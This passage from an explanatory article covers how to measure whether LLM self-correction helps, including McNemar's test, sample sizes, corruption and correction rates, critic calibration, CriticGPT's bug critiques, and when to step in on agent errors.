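Reitich points out that the pass-or-fail rule used for both scores doesn't require a single right answer. The rule can be passing a set of tests or meeting a fixed requirement. The second score must measure the revised answer itself, not the critic's opinion of it.

The standard way to compare the two counts is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It leaves out answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If revision has no overall effect, each remaining answer is as likely to be a repair as a loss. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

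In the 100-answer example, revision repaired eight answers and spoiled three. Eleven coin flips split 8–3 or more unevenly 23% of the time, so the five-point gain could easily be luck. If revision repaired 80 of 1,000 answers and spoiled 30, the gain would still be five points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only a few times in a million.

With more than about 25 changed answers, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

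(repaired − spoiled)² / (repaired + spoiled)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. When fewer answers change, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) recommend a "mid-p" version of the coin-flip calculation because they found the plain one too cautious. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which lowers the figure in the 100-answer example from 23% to 15%.

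For this test, developers need to record which answers changed, because accuracy before and after self-correction is not enough. GPT-4's net loss of eight right answers on GSM8K could come from no repairs and eight losses, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. It could also come from nine repairs and 17 losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 17% of the time.

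The test also assumes that the items are independent. Twenty steps from one solution provide less information than twenty from separate solutions, because one misunderstanding can affect them all. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) studied a model that grades the steps of maths solutions. In its analysis of how the grades related to features of the steps, accounting for which steps came from the same problem made the margins of error three to three and a half times as wide.

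### How many questions are enough?

Small gains take many questions to confirm. If a system repairs 8% of all answers and spoils 3%, a test needs about 340 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If it repairs 3% and spoils 2%, the test needs about 3,900.

It is also hard to show that a system almost never spoils a right answer. If the true corruption rate is g, the chance that revision spoils none of n right answers is (1 − g)^n. With g at 0.5%, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 600. So a developer who wants 95% confidence that the corruption rate is below 0.5% needs about 600 right answers with none spoiled, or about 750 questions for a model that is right 80% of the time. If one answer is spoiled, the developer needs about 950 right answers, and if two are spoiled, about 1,260.

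The correction rate is even harder to measure for an accurate model. If a model with 95% accuracy gives 600 right answers, it gives only about 32 wrong ones. If revision repairs ten of these, the true correction rate could be from under 20% to almost 50%. The developer can test the overall gain without knowing this rate precisely, but needs a precise rate to predict results at a different base accuracy.

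### Is 0.5% corruption a general limit?

The 0.5% figure comes from *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, in which Liu and Meng tested seven models on maths problems and on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Only the models that changed at most about 0.5% of their answers from right to wrong, as a share of their right answers, avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even. The other four lost accuracy, including GPT-5, which lost 1.8 points.

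The break-even corruption rate is the largest share of right answers that a round of self-correction can make wrong without lowering accuracy. It depends on base accuracy and the correction rate, and the table gives its values.

| Base accuracy | Repairs 5% of errors | Repairs 10% | Repairs 20% | Repairs all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 42.9% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
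| 95% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

High base accuracy is therefore only part of the explanation. At 95% accuracy, the limit falls to 0.5% only if the model also repairs just a tenth of its errors.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three models on the same 500 maths problems, and the share of right answers a model could spoil without lowering its overall accuracy varied widely. GPT-3.5 answered 332 problems correctly and repaired 45 of its errors, so its limit was 13.6%. DeepSeek answered 470 correctly and repaired five errors, so its limit was 1.1%.

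The 0.5% figure separates the models that improved from those that got worse in one group of seven, but Liu and Meng's own results also show that it does not apply to every system. Over its whole run, o3-mini could have changed another 3.4 answers in every 100 from right to wrong and still broken even. Llama3-8B gained seven points on GSM8K while changing far more than 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

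It can be uncertain whether a model is above the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corruption rate of about 0.2%. If that came from one corrupted answer out of 500, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

The limit also applies to each round, since an earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines both rates per round, so small losses can add up. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones per round but lost 6.2 points in total, which would take about four rounds even if it corrected no wrong answers.

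### Do the measured rates carry over?

Test results apply to the questions in the test, and users may ask different ones. Reitich's predictions were much less accurate for arithmetic problems from a single level of complexity than for an even mix of levels. The error on the mix was small partly because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others. Measuring each level separately helped, although predictions for the worst level in each test set were still off by about ten points on average.

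Even imperfect predictions can be good enough for deciding whether to revise. When Llama 3.2 solved the problems again after seeing Mistral's solutions, rates from two problem sets correctly predicted a loss at every level of the third. Skipping the step kept accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%, averaged over the three choices of test set. With the roles reversed, the same step raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2% on one set of 500 problems.

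Ordinary questions aren't labelled by complexity, which makes it harder to choose when to revise. Reitich looked for a substitute for such labels on GSM8K, using a system in which Qwen 2.5 chose between two answers by Llama 3.2. Over all 1,319 problems, the published rates imply that the system repaired 44 answers and spoiled 15, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Of six features of the question text, the number of sentences best separated the problems where the choice helped from those where it hurt. For problems with six or more sentences, the rates predicted a loss.

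That loss comes from five spoiled answers and only two repairs among 134 problems. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time, and Reitich picked the feature after looking at all six. He rightly calls the rule exploratory. A developer who tries several prompts, cut-offs or groupings should choose among them on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another.

### Small changes to the set-up

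Changing the order of the answers can change both rates. In another of Reitich's tests, Qwen chose among four of Llama's answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer always first. Qwen chose the first answer 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the answers, Qwen still chose the first one 67.5% of the time, but chose the original only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random choice.

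The corruption rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4% and the correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9%. Qwen had rarely replaced right answers partly because it favored the first position. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five problems, because the extra corrections partly offset the extra corruptions.

| Candidate answers | Problems | Accuracy, original first | Accuracy, shuffled |
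|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 91 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Different, but none better than the original | 81 | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| Original wrong, at least one other right | 28 | 46.4% | 64.3% |

Extra information in the prompt can make revision much more harmful. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 Python programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written about the task, Llama broke 100. Eighty-three programs broke only with the extra material and 11 broke only without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

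Because the experiment started only with programs that passed, it can't show how many faulty programs the extra material would have helped to fix. Llama had written 960 programs in all, and 603 of them failed their tests. To break even, revision would have to repair 4.6% of those 603 without Mistral's material and 16.6% with it.

A corruption rate measured on one version of a system is therefore a poor guide to the next version's rate. The developer needs to rerun the paired test after changing the model, the prompt or the information in the prompt.

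### Making the critic slower to object

If the test shows that self-correction lowers accuracy, the quickest fix is usually to reduce false alarms. Liu and Meng used a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and its loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2 (McNemar's test, p < 0.0001). The prompt made almost no difference to models that already corrupted very few answers.

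Most of the 6.4-point improvement only recovers points that GPT-4o-mini had lost by revising. Compared with never revising, the new prompt gains 0.2 points and needs several times as many model calls. Liu and Meng conclude that better prompts can prevent harm, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably takes training.

Self-correction sometimes lowers accuracy because the model loses track of the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found that models switch back and forth between answers when asked to reconsider. They propose repeating the original question after the request to reconsider and fine-tuning the model on a few examples.

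Another option is to revise an answer only when the critic is very confident that it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the critic gives each answer a probability of being wrong. Revision has a 50% chance of breaking a right answer (b) and a 50% chance of repairing a wrong one (r).

| Critic's stated confidence | Wrong answers | Right answers | Actual share wrong | Net effect of revising |
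|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 30 | 10 | 75% | +10 |
| 70–90% | 25 | 35 | 42% | −5 |
| 50–70% | 20 | 85 | 19% | −32.5 |
| Below 50% | 25 | 770 | 3% | −372.5 |

Revising every answer that the critic rates as probably wrong loses 27.5 right answers, while revising only the top group gains ten. The critic is overconfident, since a quarter of the answers in the top group are right. This doesn't matter if the developer sets the cut-off using the actual share of wrong answers, which must exceed b/(b + r), here 50%.

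Liu and Meng tested a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. The method prevented the harmful revisions, but having the model state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Telling the critic about its bias

A critic that is too strict may improve if the prompt includes its past record. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade steps from maths solutions that people had already marked. It accepted 83.1% of the steps, while the human markers had accepted 91.3%. They then had it grade new steps with a prompt that included these figures and the kinds of step it had judged too harshly. Giving it only the overall difference worked about as well.

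The published scores for 1,000 steps imply the following counts.

| | Unsound steps flagged (of 84) | Sound steps flagged (of 916) | Flag precision | d/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 144 | 11% | 1.4 |
| After | 17 | 76 | 18% | 2.4 |

False alarms fell by almost half, and the critic missed only one more unsound step. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, however, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, which could be chance. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback made the critic more lenient but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Their caution is sensible, since the main sample had only 84 unsound steps.

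The critic is also still far too inaccurate for revision. There are about 11 sound steps for every unsound one, so with b = r it would need a d/f of about 11. Its raw accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, which a developer could mistake for a solution, but a critic that approved every step would score 91.6%.

The method includes two safeguards that would suit any change to a critic. The system asks for new grades only if the measured bias exceeds both two percentage points and twice its standard error. It then keeps the new grades only if the bias shrinks on a fresh set of human-marked steps. On logic problems, the second check correctly rejected the new grades, because the grader wasn't merely too strict but lacked the skill to judge the problems. On web tasks with almost no initial bias, the first check prevented the feedback from creating a bias of 38.6 points.

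### Catching more real errors

Reducing false alarms can at best stop self-correction from lowering accuracy. To raise accuracy, the system also has to find and repair errors, and making the critic more sensitive to errors tends to produce more false alarms.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this trade-off at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated critiques on whether each one identified the inserted bug and whether it included invented bugs. Longer critiques identified more of the real bugs but included more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

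The researchers built a setting that controls the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. For each program, the system generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is a separate model's quality rating plus a bonus for each passage the critique marks as faulty. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. For self-correction, the developer could choose the bonus by trying several values and counting how many programs the system repairs and how many it spoils at each value.

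Training can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas the bonus only trades one for the other. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its original training to detect inserted bugs as well as the trained critic. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems.

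Checking the critic's objections before acting on them also helps. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while containing fewer invented bugs. For self-correction, a second check that discards 60% of false alarms and only 10% of correct flags would multiply d/f by 2.25.

We can't tell from these results how CriticGPT would affect a mostly correct set of programs. The main tests used code with a known bug, so they couldn't measure how often the critic would report a problem in a program with no bugs. An invented bug wastes a human reviewer's time, but a model that revises automatically may break working code while trying to fix the invented bug.

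*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) has the same limitation. It tests whether models overlook mistakes in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, by inserting errors into both. Adding "Wait" after a model's own mistake reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. But a prompt that encourages doubt may also lead the model to reject right answers, as "Are you sure?" did with Llama3-8B. To find out whether "Wait" helps overall, researchers would need to add it after correct answers too.

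### Waiting before stepping in

An agent working on a multi-step task may notice and fix an error without prompting, so intervening at once can be a mistake even when the critic is right. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78.

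On computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. A policy that suits one agent may therefore interrupt another too often.

Waiting before stepping in helps the developer judge which errors the model needs help with. On computer tasks, the model recovers from about 55 of every 100 errors, so at the start it needs help with about 45. At least half of the recoveries happen within two steps. After that, 73 or fewer errors are still unresolved, and the model needs help with at least 62% of them.

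Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 72% of the errors it flagged as needing help did need it, and it found 64% of all such errors. Help can rescue agents that are stuck, but it can also derail agents that would have recovered. Intervening after every error does more good than harm only if the derailment rate is less than about half the rescue rate. If the system intervenes only after flagged errors, the derailment rate can be up to 2.6 times the rescue rate.

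These are estimates, because Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions. They found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably explain part of that difference. Waiting is also a poor policy when the next step could do permanent damage, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The developer should then have the agent stop for a check, even if it would probably have corrected itself.
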